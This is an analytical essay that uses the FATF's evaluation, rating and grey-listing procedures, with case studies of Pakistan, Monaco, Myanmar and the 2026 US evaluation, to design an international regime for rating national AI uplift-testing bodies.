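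Few people can run an uplift trial, but judging one is easier, and assessors would not need to be able to run one themselves. The FATF tries to give each team at least one member who has done an evaluation before, but the first AI teams would have no one with that experience.

Some of the available experts would have divided loyalties. An assessor from a rival state could learn which weapons routes the country being evaluated tests for, and so which it overlooks. If a Chinese assessor joined a team evaluating Britain, Britain could reasonably withhold its test items but might let them examine its laws, its register of models and its dealings with ministers. A Swiss or Singaporean colleague could then read the secret files. China would have less reason to trust the result than if its own expert had seen everything, but more than if it had no assessor on the team.

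The FATF can work without a rival state, and in June 2026 it confirmed that Russia is still suspended. An AI regime would lose more by leaving out China, because every other member would have to test Chinese open-weight models.

A country could also ask for the right to reject assessors. An unlimited veto would let it choose friendly ones. Instead, it could be allowed two objections per evaluation, without giving reasons, as long as the replacements came from a list it did not write.

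Developers' employees should not rate governments, even though they know the most about how frontier models behave. An assessor employed by one company could see a competitor's unreleased model, or mark down a testing body that had delayed the company's own product. Former employees who still hold shares in the company pose a similar problem. The FATF requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure would probably be too weak here because there are so few companies and they are worth so much. Developers could still give evidence, as banks do in a FATF evaluation, and their former employees could become assessors once they had sold their shares and spent a year or two elsewhere.

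### How long a rating stays true

The FATF's six-year cycle would be very slow for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many AI benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead on that index changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that rate the lead would change hands about 44 times during one FATF cycle.

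A FATF report is already out of date when it is published. The Plenary discusses it at least 29 weeks after the visit, and the FATF aims to publish within six weeks of that discussion but can take longer. The FATF (2026) adopted Singapore's report in mid-February 2026, and APG listed it on 8 May. Canada's was adopted on 19 June and published on 30 September. At that pace, the newest evidence in a report is about ten months old on the day of publication, as it was in Belgium's. The leader on Epoch's index would change about six times in those ten months, and about 13 times in total by a year after publication.

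The standard can also become outdated during an evaluation. The FATF judges a country by the rules in force when its technical submission is due, about 15 months before the Plenary. If an AI regime worked on the same timetable and revised its test methods every six months, it would be judging states by methods it had already replaced two or three times.

A change in which company leads doesn't necessarily mean a change in danger, because two companies may take turns leading by a small margin. Epoch's index also measures general ability rather than how much help a model gives with weapons. Some findings would therefore remain valid for much longer than others.

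| Finding in the report | What it is worth a year after publication |
|---|---|
| The law lets the testing body demand any model | Still true unless parliament has changed the law |
| Staff record new models within two weeks | Probably still true if the staff and budget are similar |
| The question set separates weak models from dangerous ones | Doubtful, because newer models may answer nearly everything |
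| A particular model gives novices little uplift | Possibly still true of that model, but it says little about its successors |

This is a good reason to rate the institution rather than any one test, much as a food inspector checks the kitchen rather than one dish. Assessors could ask whether the testing body replaces question sets once models master them, how it decides when a new model needs a laboratory trial, and whether it has ever withdrawn a conclusion that newer evidence contradicted. If Marenia's staff had repeated the trial on the successor to their ten-month-old model without being asked, that would be better evidence of how well they will test next year than the original trial was.

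Rating the institution could lead assessors to reward procedures that look good but detect nothing. They would still have to examine some actual tests in depth, as samples of how the institution works.

Institutions can also get worse quickly, as Britain's did during its 17 days without new American models. A testing body could lose its best staff to a developer within a few months. The FATF's follow-up would be too slow to catch this, since a country with good ratings normally reports back only after three years.

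An AI regime could instead require a government to report certain events within 30 days, such as losing access to a major developer's models, cutting the testing budget by a quarter, or finding that a model has crossed the threshold. Assessors could then review the affected rating. The rating for detection could also expire after a year unless assessors renewed it, while the ratings for laws could last until the next full evaluation.

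Yearly renewals need not take much of assessors' time. The FATF already makes short visits to check that countries on the grey list have finished their reforms, normally sending at least five people for two days. Ten such visits would take about 100 person-days, compared with 65 to 96 for a single full visit by five or six assessors. In two days, a team could check the register, question the staff about one recent test and run a drill with an invented result. It would probably notice if half the biologists had left, but it could easily miss a flaw in the design of a new trial.

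## Agreeing the ratings, and where politics enters

The assessors propose a country's ratings, but only the Plenary can make them official. Its members are governments that face evaluations of their own, and many are allies or rivals of the country under discussion or have business there. Whether the final ratings reflect evidence or politics depends partly on how much these governments can change the proposed ratings.

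### From draft to adopted report

Under the FATF's October 2024 Procedures, delegations have two weeks to comment in writing on the draft report and can name issues they want to discuss. The co-chairs of the evaluations group, a committee of members that meets before the Plenary, then choose the most important issues, usually five and never more than seven. They consult the country and the assessors, and consider what other delegations most want to raise. Secretariat staff who worked on the report stay out of the choice as far as possible.

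The evaluations group discusses the list first. If it settles an issue by consensus, the Plenary is only told the result. MONEYVAL, the European regional body, follows much the same procedure, according to Council of Europe minutes. Before its plenary considered Estonia's report, a working group discussed four key issues, several of them about effectiveness outcomes, and the group's co-chairs brought the plenary a recommendation on each.

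At the FATF Plenary, the assessors present their main findings, the country makes a short statement, and the delegations discuss the key issues and the actions the country must take. This takes three to four hours on average. A country receives 51 ratings. If each key issue concerns one rating, at least 44 are not debated unless delegations have time to raise other points.

The Plenary can order a change to the text only by consensus. Suppose assessors rated Marenia, the fictional country, low on detection, and Marenia asked for moderate. Twelve delegations support the higher rating, but two object that a trial with 120 novices proves little, so there is no consensus and the rating stays low. A hostile government that wanted to lower one of Marenia's other ratings would also need a consensus.

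The rule therefore protects the assessors' text from a country's allies and its opponents. Similarly, a country's status on the lists stays the same if members cannot agree on whether to change it.

However, the report belongs to the FATF, not the assessors, and the Plenary decides its final wording. The Plenary can also adopt a report subject to amendments, or postpone it until the next meeting. A determined group of governments might threaten delay to get a change that it could not get by argument.

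### Where bargaining can still happen

Before the draft goes to the Plenary, the assessors can change a rating without anyone's consent. The country comments on two drafts and meets the assessors in person, usually with at least one co-chair of the evaluations group present. Much of this discussion is useful, because the country may have found a case file that the assessors missed. But assessors who expect a long fight over a low rating might settle for a moderate one. Outsiders never see the drafts, so they cannot tell whether a rating rose because of new evidence or to avoid a fight.

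The consensus rule also works only if somebody objects. Suppose an ally of the country proposes a higher rating than the evidence supports. With Russia suspended, 37 other members could object. If each had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be 98 per cent. In practice, the members' decisions are not independent. Small delegations cannot study every report, and a government that expects its own evaluation next year may prefer not to annoy the members who will judge it.

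Some ratings also matter more to a country than others because they decide how closely the FATF monitors it. The FATF puts a country into "enhanced follow-up", its closer form of monitoring, if the country is partially compliant with five Recommendations, has moderate ratings on six outcomes, or has a low rating on one. In 2026 Canada was partially compliant with four Recommendations and had five moderate ratings and no low ones, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). It therefore stayed in regular follow-up, in which a country mostly reports on its own progress.

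One more partially compliant or moderate rating would have put Canada under closer monitoring. Nothing suggests that Canada bargained for this result, and some countries will always be close to a threshold. But a government in that position has a strong reason to dispute a single rating, whatever it thinks of the other 50.

### Pakistan and the Emirates

The FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018, mainly over terrorist financing, and removed it in October 2022. Pakistan belongs only to the regional body for Asia and the Pacific, while India, its long-standing rival, is a full member of the FATF. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan was on the list because of India. Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that he had confirmed its complaints about India's role.

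Jaishankar's statement is good evidence that India lobbied against Pakistan, but weaker evidence that the lobbying decided the matter. He was speaking to a domestic audience and had a reason to claim credit, and under the consensus rule India could not have listed Pakistan alone. According to press reports in 2018, the United States and several European governments proposed the listing, and China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections.

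The timing gives critics a better argument, because the FATF listed Pakistan before its regional body had evaluated it under the newer method, which rates effectiveness. The FATF doesn't have to wait for an evaluation, because any delegation with "direct and specific knowledge" of serious problems in a country can nominate it for review. Politics can easily enter here, since governments choose which countries to nominate.

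But Pakistan received low ratings on ten of the eleven outcomes in its later evaluation, which would have qualified it for the FATF's listing review without a nomination. India and the governments that proposed the listing may have had political motives and still been right about Pakistan's weaknesses.

Pakistan also complained about how long it stayed on the list. By June 2021 it had completed 26 of the 27 actions in its plan, but the FATF kept it on the list and added a second plan with seven more. The remaining action from the first plan was to show that Pakistan investigated and prosecuted the leaders of UN-designated terrorist groups, which was central to why the FATF had listed it.

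Pakistan had a stronger complaint about who reviewed its progress. India co-chaired the regional group that did this work, and in March 2019 Pakistan's finance minister asked the FATF to replace India as co-chair. Pakistan had good reason to doubt the Indian co-chair's fairness, even if the co-chair behaved perfectly. An AI regime could avoid this problem by barring a country's declared rivals and close allies from chairing its review.

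The United Arab Emirates spent much less time on the list, from March 2022 to February 2024. Critics suspected that its wealth and allies had helped it get off. In April 2024 the European Parliament refused to take the Emirates off the European Union's list of high-risk countries, partly out of concern about the evasion of sanctions on Russia. The EU removed the country in 2025.

The difference in time proves little by itself, because the two countries had different plans and the Emirates had far more money to carry out its own. The European Parliament was hardly neutral either, since its members were also thinking about foreign policy. A better test would compare the evidence that the FATF accepted for similar actions in the two plans, such as prosecutions. Outsiders cannot do this in full, because the FATF does not publish the evidence that countries submit.

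### Russia and Myanmar

The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023 (FATF, 2026), exactly a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The suspension was openly a response to the war. The FATF's 2019 evaluation of Russia had been fairly favourable about the country's understanding of its risks. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to black-list Russia as well, but the FATF has not done so.

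Critics can call the FATF's suspension of Russia political because it had little to do with Russia's money-laundering controls, and its refusal to black-list Russia political because Russia still has friends among the members. A simpler defence of the refusal is that the black list is for countries with dangerous gaps in their controls, and a government that invades its neighbour can still police its financial system competently. However, a state that uses its banks to evade sanctions could also have good controls on paper, so the 2019 ratings aren't enough to decide whether Russia belongs on the list today.

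The most recent case is Myanmar, which the FATF black-listed in October 2022 after it missed a deadline for reforms. On 30 October 2026, the last day of the Plenary, Reuters reported that Japan wanted Myanmar taken off the list. The story, published by bdnews24 as *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026), relies on two unnamed sources. One, a senior Japanese official, said that removal would make business with Myanmar easier and help its economy recover. The other said that at least one other major Asian country supported the idea.

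According to the official, Japan based its argument on trade and Myanmar's economy, not on progress against money laundering, which the FATF had found in June to be limited. If the two sources were right, this is clear evidence of an attempt to use the list for political ends.

Japan's attempt to have Myanmar removed failed, at least for now. Myanmar stayed on the list, and the FATF repeated its call for action against the fraud and scam centres there, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). The FATF also warned that it would consider countermeasures if it saw no further progress by February 2027, the National Law Review reported. The consensus rule probably made Japan's task harder, since any government could block the removal by withholding its agreement. But the same rule could keep a country on the list after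 it had finished its reforms, if a rival refused to agree to its removal.

### Why poor countries get worse ratings

In the FATF's ratings, the least developed countries have scored low on 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed, while Canada had no low ratings in 2026 and the United States had two.

FATF members also rarely reach the review that can lead to listing. According to Japan Today's *Int'l body calls on Japan for stronger anti-money laundering actions*, the FATF had evaluated 29 of its members in the previous round by 2021, when Japan's last report came out. Eight, including Britain and Italy, went into regular follow-up, and 19, including the United States, China and Japan, into enhanced follow-up. Only Iceland and Turkey went into the listing review. None of the 18 jurisdictions left on the grey list after October 2026 is a FATF member in its own right.

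Bias is one possible explanation. The FATF's first black list, of 2000 to 2006, named only non-members, and South Africa is the only African country among its 38 member governments today. But regional bodies, rather than FATF members, usually grade the poorest countries, often with assessors from neighbouring countries, who have less reason to look down on them. In the first results of the current round, which covered seven countries, only Latvia was rated high on understanding its risks. Latvia is not a FATF member, and it finished ahead of Austria and Belgium, which are. One country is a very small sample, but Latvia's result would be surprising if members simply favoured each other.

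The standard could be unfair even if the assessors are fair. Rich countries wrote most of it, with banks and well-funded police in mind. In an economy where most people use cash and few firms keep books, assessors will find few of the records they usually rely on. The October Plenary agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, which suggests the FATF's members see some problem with the present approach.

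Greater risk explains the gap less well. According to the FATF, the United States faces one of the world's largest and most complex illicit-finance risks, and it still did well on nine outcomes. Many poor countries attract little foreign dirty money. Since assessors rate a country's defences in relation to its risks, a good rating should be easier to earn for a country with small risks.

Lack of capacity fits the pattern best. A government with few investigators, accountants and judges will probably do badly on nearly every outcome, which roughly matches the 84 per cent figure. A rich country tends to have one or two gaps, often because a powerful profession has resisted regulation. The United States has enough money and staff to supervise lawyers and estate agents, but its politicians have mostly decided not to. The same low rating can therefore mean that a government cannot act or that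 it will not, and these call for different responses.

No statistical study appears to have settled whether FATF ratings follow alliances or income after accounting for actual risk. Such a study would need a measure of risk that does not depend on the FATF, and few exist. The Basel AML Index, which ranks countries by money-laundering risk, uses the FATF's ratings as a major component, so it is only partly independent of them.

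Researchers could get a better test by comparing evaluations led by governments with similar ones led by the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. Under the FATF's Procedures, these two bodies are expected to lead five or six evaluations between them in each round. If government assessors consistently gave their allies higher ratings than IMF staff gave to similar countries, the critics would have much better evidence. With so few cases, though, researchers would need several rounds to detect anything but a large difference.

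### The case that the ratings are rigorous

The FATF publishes its criteria, so anyone can check a rating against them. The three outside reviewers look for conclusions that the analysis does not support and for decisions that conflict with earlier ones. Other members, regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank can also raise serious problems. The report goes through a further check after the Plenary, before the FATF publishes it.

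Wealth and European Union membership have not kept countries off the grey list either. The FATF listed Malta in 2021, Croatia and Bulgaria in 2023 and Monaco in 2024. It has also listed three of its own members, Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, in recent years. Malta and Monaco were listed even though they had powerful neighbours who might have protected them, which suggests that the lists do not only follow power.

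But none of these is a G7 country, and the FATF has been gentler with G7 members. Ando's *Japan must step up fight on money laundering* describes how the FATF publicly criticised Japan in 2014 for its "continued failure" to fix serious problems it had found in 2008. Japan had been slow for almost six years, but the FATF did not black-list it. A public rebuke is still unpleasant for a government, and a rich country with a working legal system may deserve more patience. It is hard to say whether a poorer country would have received the same patience.

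### The United States in 2026

The evaluation of the United States was a good test of whether the FATF could mark down its most powerful member. Before the result, *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER*, an article in the trade journal Money Laundering Bulletin, asked whether the country would ever be on the grey list and whether its government would respond to criticism with "reform or bluster".

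Assessors visited the United States in March 2026, the Plenary adopted their report in October, and the FATF released it on 1 December, according to Jarvis (2026), *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says*. The United States was rated compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations, and high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes.

Plenty of evidence supports the good ratings. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper report, cites 6,441 individual convictions under the main federal money-laundering laws from 2021 to 2025 and more than $18 billion recovered from crime. Giles Thomson, the FATF's president, called the American system world-leading in many respects.

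The other two outcomes were rated low. Supervision outside finance was low because lawyers, accountants and estate agents still have no comprehensive duties to prevent money laundering. The other was outcome 5, which covers whether the authorities can find out who owns a company. The country's record on company ownership shows how the FATF responded as the rules changed.

| When | What the United States did | How the FATF rated it |
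|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Had no general duty for companies to report their owners | Non-compliant on Recommendation 24 (company ownership), low on outcome 5 |
| 2024 | Began to collect ownership reports in January | Raised to largely compliant on Recommendation 24 |
| March 2025 | Exempted American companies and American owners | No new rating |
| 2026 | Made the exemption permanent in August | Partially compliant on Recommendation 24, low on outcome 5 |

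The 2016 outcome rating comes from FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), and the higher rating for the law comes from FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). The final rule of August 2026 came after the assessors' visit, so it did not count towards the ratings. Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026) explains that the Treasury will also delete information it has already collected about American owners.

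According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), a commentary that quotes the FATF's report at length, the assessors noted that the duty now covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, while the original plan was to cover 32 million companies. They found that the United States had not shown that the narrower rule was proportionate to the country's risks, and asked it to remove the exemption for American owners, which its government had just made permanent.

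The US government's own auditor, GAO, had reached a similar view. In *Corporate Transparency* (2026), published in May, it urged the Treasury to address the gaps in ownership information that the exemptions had created. This makes it harder to argue that the low rating reflected foreign hostility to the administration, and suggests that the assessors were not unusually harsh.

The partially compliant rating seems defensible, although the country had exempted nearly all its companies and a stricter assessor might have chosen non-compliant. Since 2018 American banks have had to identify the owners of many corporate customers, and the assessors accepted that investigators could find a company's owners in complex cases. They criticised the lack of quick and systematic access to that information.

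The rating for supervision outside finance is also easy to misread. In 2016 the United States was rated moderate on outcomes 3 and 4, and by 2026 outcome 3 had risen while outcome 4 had fallen to low. But the definitions had changed. Outcome 3 used to cover supervision of both banks and non-financial businesses, and outcome 4 covered how well both groups protected themselves. Now outcome 3 covers banks and outcome 4 covers non-financial businesses, so strong banks can no longer raise the rating for unregulated lawyers. The fall may therefore reflect an old weakness that the FATF now sees more clearly rather than a growing one.

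The result shows that the FATF can give its most powerful member the lowest rating on a subject that its government cares about, but not that the FATF would put that member on a list. Two low ratings put the United States in enhanced follow-up, where it already was in the previous round, and are far fewer than the number that triggers a listing review. American diplomats therefore had little reason to ask other members for support. They might have lobbied much harder if one more low rating could have led to the grey list.

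A delegation can also nominate a country for review if it has seriously weakened its laws since its last evaluation. The United States arguably weakened its laws this much in March 2025, but no government is known to have nominated it. There was a reasonable case for waiting, since a full evaluation was due a year later, but Pakistan did not get the same patience in 2018.

Pycraft notes that on 6 November, before outsiders could read the report, the Treasury announced that the FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. That was true of only nine outcomes. An AI regime could make such selective announcements harder by publishing all the ratings on the day its members adopt them, even if the full text needs more time.

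### When the judges own the laboratories

An AI regime would have fewer members than the FATF to protect the assessors' text. The network of testing bodies has ten founding members, so only eight would remain after excluding the country being rated and the ally that speaks for it. If each had a one-in-ten chance of objecting to an undeserved increase in the rating, the chance of at least one objection would be about 57 per cent, compared with 98 per cent at the FATF.

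The members would also depend heavily on the United States, one of the countries they rated. American companies build most of the leading closed models, and the British testing body lost access to new ones for 17 days in 2026 at the White House's request. If British assessors found that the United States had ignored its own testers' warnings and deserved a low rating on decisions, their government would have to consider whether the next interruption might last longer. The members could reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance that nobody may restrict access to models in response to a rating, though they would struggle to prove that a rating was the reason for a restriction.

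A low rating for China's testing could help American companies argue that other countries should avoid Chinese models, and Chinese companies could use a low American rating in the same way. Developers would probably lobby their governments about ratings, as banks do about financial rules, but there are far fewer developers than banks and each has more at stake.

Including both China and the United States would make the consensus rule stronger. If China's friends tried to raise its rating, the United States would probably object, and the assessors' text would stand. China would do the same if American allies tried to raise the American rating. The two governments would fight over who became an assessor and which documents assessors could see, so the rules on those points would need to be especially firm. In a regime without China, American allies would have to provide the check on the United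 States themselves.

Governments with no frontier developer could also provide officials for the most sensitive jobs, such as chairing the discussion of the American or British report. Two such countries, Kenya and Singapore, already belong to the network. Such governments would not be completely independent, since they want access to the same models, but they would have no company of their own to protect. The FATF can also draw independent assessors from the IMF and the World Bank. AI has no obvious equivalent, since the UN panel only summarises research.

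The American ownership rules suggest a problem that a future AI regime should expect. A government might examine foreign open-weight models carefully but let its own companies decide what to show its testers, and defend this as support for a national industry. The FATF's assessors found that the United States had not justified its exemption on grounds of risk, and AI assessors should ask governments to justify theirs on the same grounds.

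### Three signs of a political rating

An outsider can check whether a rating matches the written findings by removing the country's name and ratings from a published chapter and asking ten experienced assessors to grade it. If most of them rate it low and the Plenary had rated it moderate, somebody probably raised the rating without changing the analysis. The American chapter on ownership would probably pass this test. It was rated low, and its assessors described an exemption for domestic companies, no checks on the reports, and state registries that rarely record owners.

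This check would miss cases where the Plenary had rewritten the findings as well as the ratings. An AI regime could deal with this by publishing the assessors' proposed ratings next to the adopted ones, with a reason for each change. If much of the evidence were secret, the public text might also contain too little detail for outsiders to grade, so people with security clearance would have to do the blind grading.

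Another sign is that similar countries get different ratings, especially close to a threshold. Canada's five moderate ratings, one fewer than the number that triggers enhanced follow-up, are not evidence of bargaining on their own. But suppose the FATF had evaluated 40 countries, and twelve had exactly five moderate ratings while only two had six. That drop would be hard to explain by chance, and would suggest that countries were bargaining to avoid a sixth. A ten-member AI regime would have too few countries for this test, but it could give the same anonymous file to two teams of assessors, one from the country's allies and one from elsewhere, and compare their ratings.

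The clearest sign of political influence would be a rating or listing that changes when diplomatic relations do, without any new evidence. Myanmar will be a test case in February 2027. The FATF has publicly asked for reforms, including investigations and prosecutions for money laundering and action against scam centres. If it removes Myanmar from its list soon afterwards and can point to those reforms, Japan's lobbying may not have mattered, but removing Myanmar without them would give critics their strongest evidence so far.

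The United States is due to report on its progress in about October 2029. If the FATF then accepted that the country had dealt with its shortcomings on company ownership while the exemption for Americans remained, outsiders would have good reason to suspect politics. An AI regime would need the same kind of public record. Suppose a country received a low rating for timing because its testers saw models only after release, and the regime raised that rating a month after the country signed a trade deal with two other members. Anyone should be able to look up whether the testers had received any models earlier than before.

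## Deciding who is listed and who comes off

The FATF uses a country's ratings to decide whether to consider it for listing. Its first black list, which ran from 2000 to 2006, worked differently, and complaints about it help explain the present rules.

### The first black list

In June 2000 the FATF named 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative in the fight against money laundering, including Russia, Israel, Liechtenstein and the Bahamas. It added eight more in 2001. The FATF's members had chosen which places to review and written the 25 criteria for judging them, on matters such as bank secrecy and anonymous accounts.

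The countries on the list had no vote on the criteria or the result. No FATF member ever appeared on it, so those listed could reasonably complain that a club of mostly rich countries was judging outsiders by a test it did not face. The IMF and the World Bank also disliked the approach, because they wanted assessments to be voluntary and the same for every country. When they agreed to help with assessments in 2002, the FATF agreed to stop adding countries to the list while they tried out a common method.

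The list got all 23 places to change their laws, and the FATF removed the last of them, Myanmar, in October 2006. But Myanmar is on today's black list, so getting a country to pass laws was not enough.

De Koker's editorial *FATF greylisting* (2024) traces the present lists to this "naming and shaming" and to the assessment method that the FATF introduced in 2002. Once the FATF and the regional bodies were evaluating all countries by the same method, they could use the ratings to choose which countries to examine more closely, members as well as non-members.

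Until 2016, the grey list included some countries that had not committed to reform. Now every country on it has promised to carry out a plan, so De Koker thinks being listed should be a good sign, though banks and governments mostly treat it as a warning.

### Who qualifies for review

Under the October 2024 Procedures, the Plenary refers a country to the review group (ICRG) if its evaluation meets any of these conditions:

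1. It is non-compliant or partially compliant with 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations.
2. It has one of those two ratings on at least three of six core Recommendations. These cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions on terrorists, customer checks, record keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.
3. It is low or moderate on nine or more of the eleven outcomes, with at least two low.
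4. It is low on six or more outcomes.

The FATF's amendments of June 2026 may have changed these figures.

A country can also enter by nomination, as Pakistan did. The nominating government must write at least a month before the review group meets and supply evidence such as specific cases. The Plenary then decides whether to accept the nomination. A nominated country does not get the one-year grace period that others get before listing. The FATF also reviews countries that belong to neither the FATF nor a regional body, or that delay publishing their evaluations.

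The FATF then actively reviews a qualifying country only if it is a FATF member, has a high income by the World Bank's definition and more than two banks, or has more than $10 billion of "broad money" (roughly its cash and bank deposits). The broad money threshold used to be $5 billion, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *FATF grey list* (2025). The other qualifying countries go into a pool, where their regional bodies monitor them, but the FATF can still move one to active review at any time.

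For the poorest countries, the filter matters more than the ratings, because their ratings are usually low enough to trigger referral. Assessors have rated 84 per cent of outcomes in the least developed countries as low, so a typical one has about nine low outcomes out of eleven, and six are enough for referral. The FATF (2024) expected the new filter to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in this round.

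The FATF's Procedures are less generous to least developed countries than its announcement was. The FATF announced that it would not prioritise a least developed country for review unless it agreed that the country posed a significant risk. But under the Procedures, a least developed country with more than $10 billion of broad money goes into the pool unless the review group agrees by consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. One objecting government could therefore force a review, whereas under the announced rule it could have prevented one. The Procedures do give such a country two years to improve instead of one, unless the group agrees that the risk is too great to wait.

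### How one rating can decide a referral

Suppose a country is rated substantial on two outcomes, moderate on six and low on three. Nine outcomes are low or moderate and more than two are low, so the Plenary refers the country to the process that can lead to the grey list. If the assessors raise one moderate outcome to substantial, only eight are low or moderate, and the Plenary does not refer the country, provided its compliance ratings are sound. The country would still face enhanced follow-up because of its low ratings.

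| Substantial | Moderate | Low | Referred on these ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | No |
| 0 | 11 | 0 | No |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | No |

The third row shows the country after it has improved its worst outcome from low to moderate, which doesn't help it avoid referral. A government that mainly wants to avoid referral should therefore work on the moderate outcome closest to substantial, even if it is failing badly elsewhere. The last row is also odd, because a country that achieves almost nothing on five outcomes avoids referral while one with only two low ratings does not.

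Honest disagreement between assessors could also change the result. Suppose a second, equally fair team had a one-in-ten chance of rating each of the six moderate outcomes substantial, and the same chance of rating each of the two substantial outcomes moderate. If it left the low ratings unchanged, the country would escape about 40 per cent of the time.

A country near this line has the same reason to dispute a single rating as a country near the line for enhanced follow-up, but it has more at stake. A country that the Plenary refers still has time to avoid listing, though, which somewhat softens the consequences of crossing the line.

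### Monaco's way on and off the list

A country under active review normally gets a one-year observation period to work on the actions in its evaluation report. A regional team called a joint group then judges each action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. If all are at least largely addressed, the country leaves the process without being listed. Otherwise, the joint group writes a revised action plan with deadlines, the government commits to it at a high political level, and the FATF puts the country on the grey list. If the government refuses to commit, the FATF issues a separate public warning and tells its members to have their banks make extra checks.

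According to SAMIFIN's figures, the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions by October 2024 and had never publicly named 25 of them. Some presumably fixed their problems in time, while others may still have been under observation. De Koker says only a few countries have made the changes within a year, and would allow another six to twelve months or set a period for each country. South Africa's report of June 2021 called for 67 actions. Eight strategic weaknesses remained when the FATF listed the country in February 2023, so it was much safer when it entered the grey list than it had been during the previous 20 months.

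MONEYVAL, Monaco's regional body, published a critical report on the country in January 2023. The FATF put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024 and removed it, along with three other countries, in October 2026. Monaco's finance minister, Pierre-André Chiappori, said in Montecarlonews' *Lotta al riciclaggio e al finanziamento del terrorismo* (2024) that Monaco's plan was fairly short. It called for more staff at the financial supervisor, more requests to other countries for legal help, and more effective and more frequent penalties.

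Monaco had its laws in place long before it had results. By December 2024 it had good ratings on 39 of the 40 Recommendations, according to Monaco Tribune's *Anti-money laundering efforts hailed by Council of Europe, removal from grey list* (2024), but it stayed on the list for almost two more years. Montecarlonews' *Lotta al riciclaggio di denaro* (2025) reported that during that time it hired three magistrates, two of them for a new financial-crime unit. Money-laundering convictions rose from three in 2021 to 28 in 2025, according to the authorities' own figures in Sky News Arabia's *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*.

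Monaco had hoped to leave the grey list in June 2026. The FATF's team made its last visit in September, and the Plenary removed the country on 30 October, two years and four months after listing it, according to WebTimeMedias' *Monaco sort de la liste grise du GAFI* (2026). Côte d'Ivoire took two years, Bulgaria about three and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about four. De Koker had warned that plans requiring "sustained" improvement keep a country on the list for at least three years. Monaco and Côte d'Ivoire left sooner, so that warning seems too pessimistic, at least for countries that can move quickly.

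If a grey-listed country misses its deadlines on most of its actions, the FATF can call for extra checks and eventually for countermeasures. In October 2026 it warned Vietnam, which is on the list, that it would consider next steps if it saw no tangible improvements by the next Plenary, according to *International cooperation* (2026) from Finanssivalvonta, the Finnish supervisor.

### Whether the reforms last

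A government could pass laws and start a few prosecutions just to get off the list. To guard against this, the FATF counts only measures in force by the reporting deadline and sends a team to the country before removing it. The team must have followed the country's progress and know its plan, and it meets officials, private firms and a minister. Before the country can come off the list, the team must find that the reforms are in place, that the country is sustaining them and that the government intends to continue.

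Two days is a short time to establish that a country is sustaining its reforms, so the team must rely heavily on the country's record. Monaco fined about 15 companies nearly €10 million between December 2025 and September 2026, including €6 million for the Swiss bank UBS. A fine on a large bank is harder to fake than a new law, and it suggests the supervisor is willing to upset important firms. But Monaco imposed all of these fines while it was trying to leave the list, and it is not yet clear whether they will continue.

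The FATF can also remove a country from the grey list without rating its whole system again. Pakistan still had its ten low effectiveness ratings when it left the list, because its regional body had not re-rated them. Its police and courts may have improved a great deal by then, but any improvement would not have appeared in the published ratings.

The FATF has grey-listed some countries more than once, including Cambodia, Nicaragua, Panama and Pakistan, according to the Basel Institute. They may have let their reforms lapse, but the FATF has also made its tests harder, so a country could fail a second time without getting worse. De Koker's explanation is that small economies may not be able to keep paying for the investigators and supervisors who helped get them off the list.

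After removal from the grey list, countries work with their regional bodies until the next evaluation. If a country's system weakens seriously before then, for example because a court strips investigators of their powers, the Plenary can demand a report on the weakness. But other governments or the Secretariat must first notice the problem, and a slow loss of staff is much harder to notice than a court ruling.

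### A listing rule for uplift testing

An AI regime could scale down the FATF's conditions to fit the five illustrative outcomes: coverage, timing, detection, conclusions and decisions. Nine of eleven outcomes is about the same share as four of five, and six of eleven is close to three of five. The regime would then refer a country if either of these were true:

1. It is low or moderate on at least four outcomes, with at least one low.
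2. It is low on at least three outcomes.

A rating of "not demonstrated" would count as low.

With only five ratings, much depends on each one. The fictional country Marenia is rated substantial for coverage and moderate for timing and conclusions, so whether it is referred depends on the two disputed ratings.

| Detection | Decisions | Outcomes low or moderate | Referred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Substantial | 3, none low | No |
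| Moderate | Moderate | 4, none low | No |
| Low | Substantial | 3, one low | No |
| Low | Moderate | 4, one low | Yes |

If the health ministry's files brought Marenia's rating for decisions down to low, the regime would refer it whatever its rating for detection was. The regime could reduce the effect of chance by adding a rule for close cases. Whenever a one-grade change to a single outcome would alter the result, a second team from other countries would grade that outcome from the same evidence, without seeing the first rating. If the teams disagreed, the outcomes group at the Plenary would have to discuss the disagreement and publish its reasons.

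The FATF gives extra weight to its six core Recommendations. An AI regime might want to do the same for detection, since a testing body that cannot detect uplift is of little use even if it tests on time. But few governments could show that their trials would find a modest effect, so referring every country with a low detection rating would probably mean referring most countries. It would be better to start such referrals once good trials are more common.

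A country would then get a year to improve before being listed, as the FATF allows. A testing body could add missing models to its register within weeks and rewrite a misleading summary in a day, but a new laboratory trial could take longer than a year. The regime should therefore accept a funded trial with a published design and a start date as enough progress for the first year, and require the results before removing the country from the list.

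The priority filter should select countries whose poor testing endangers people elsewhere. One version would cover any country that meets either of two tests:

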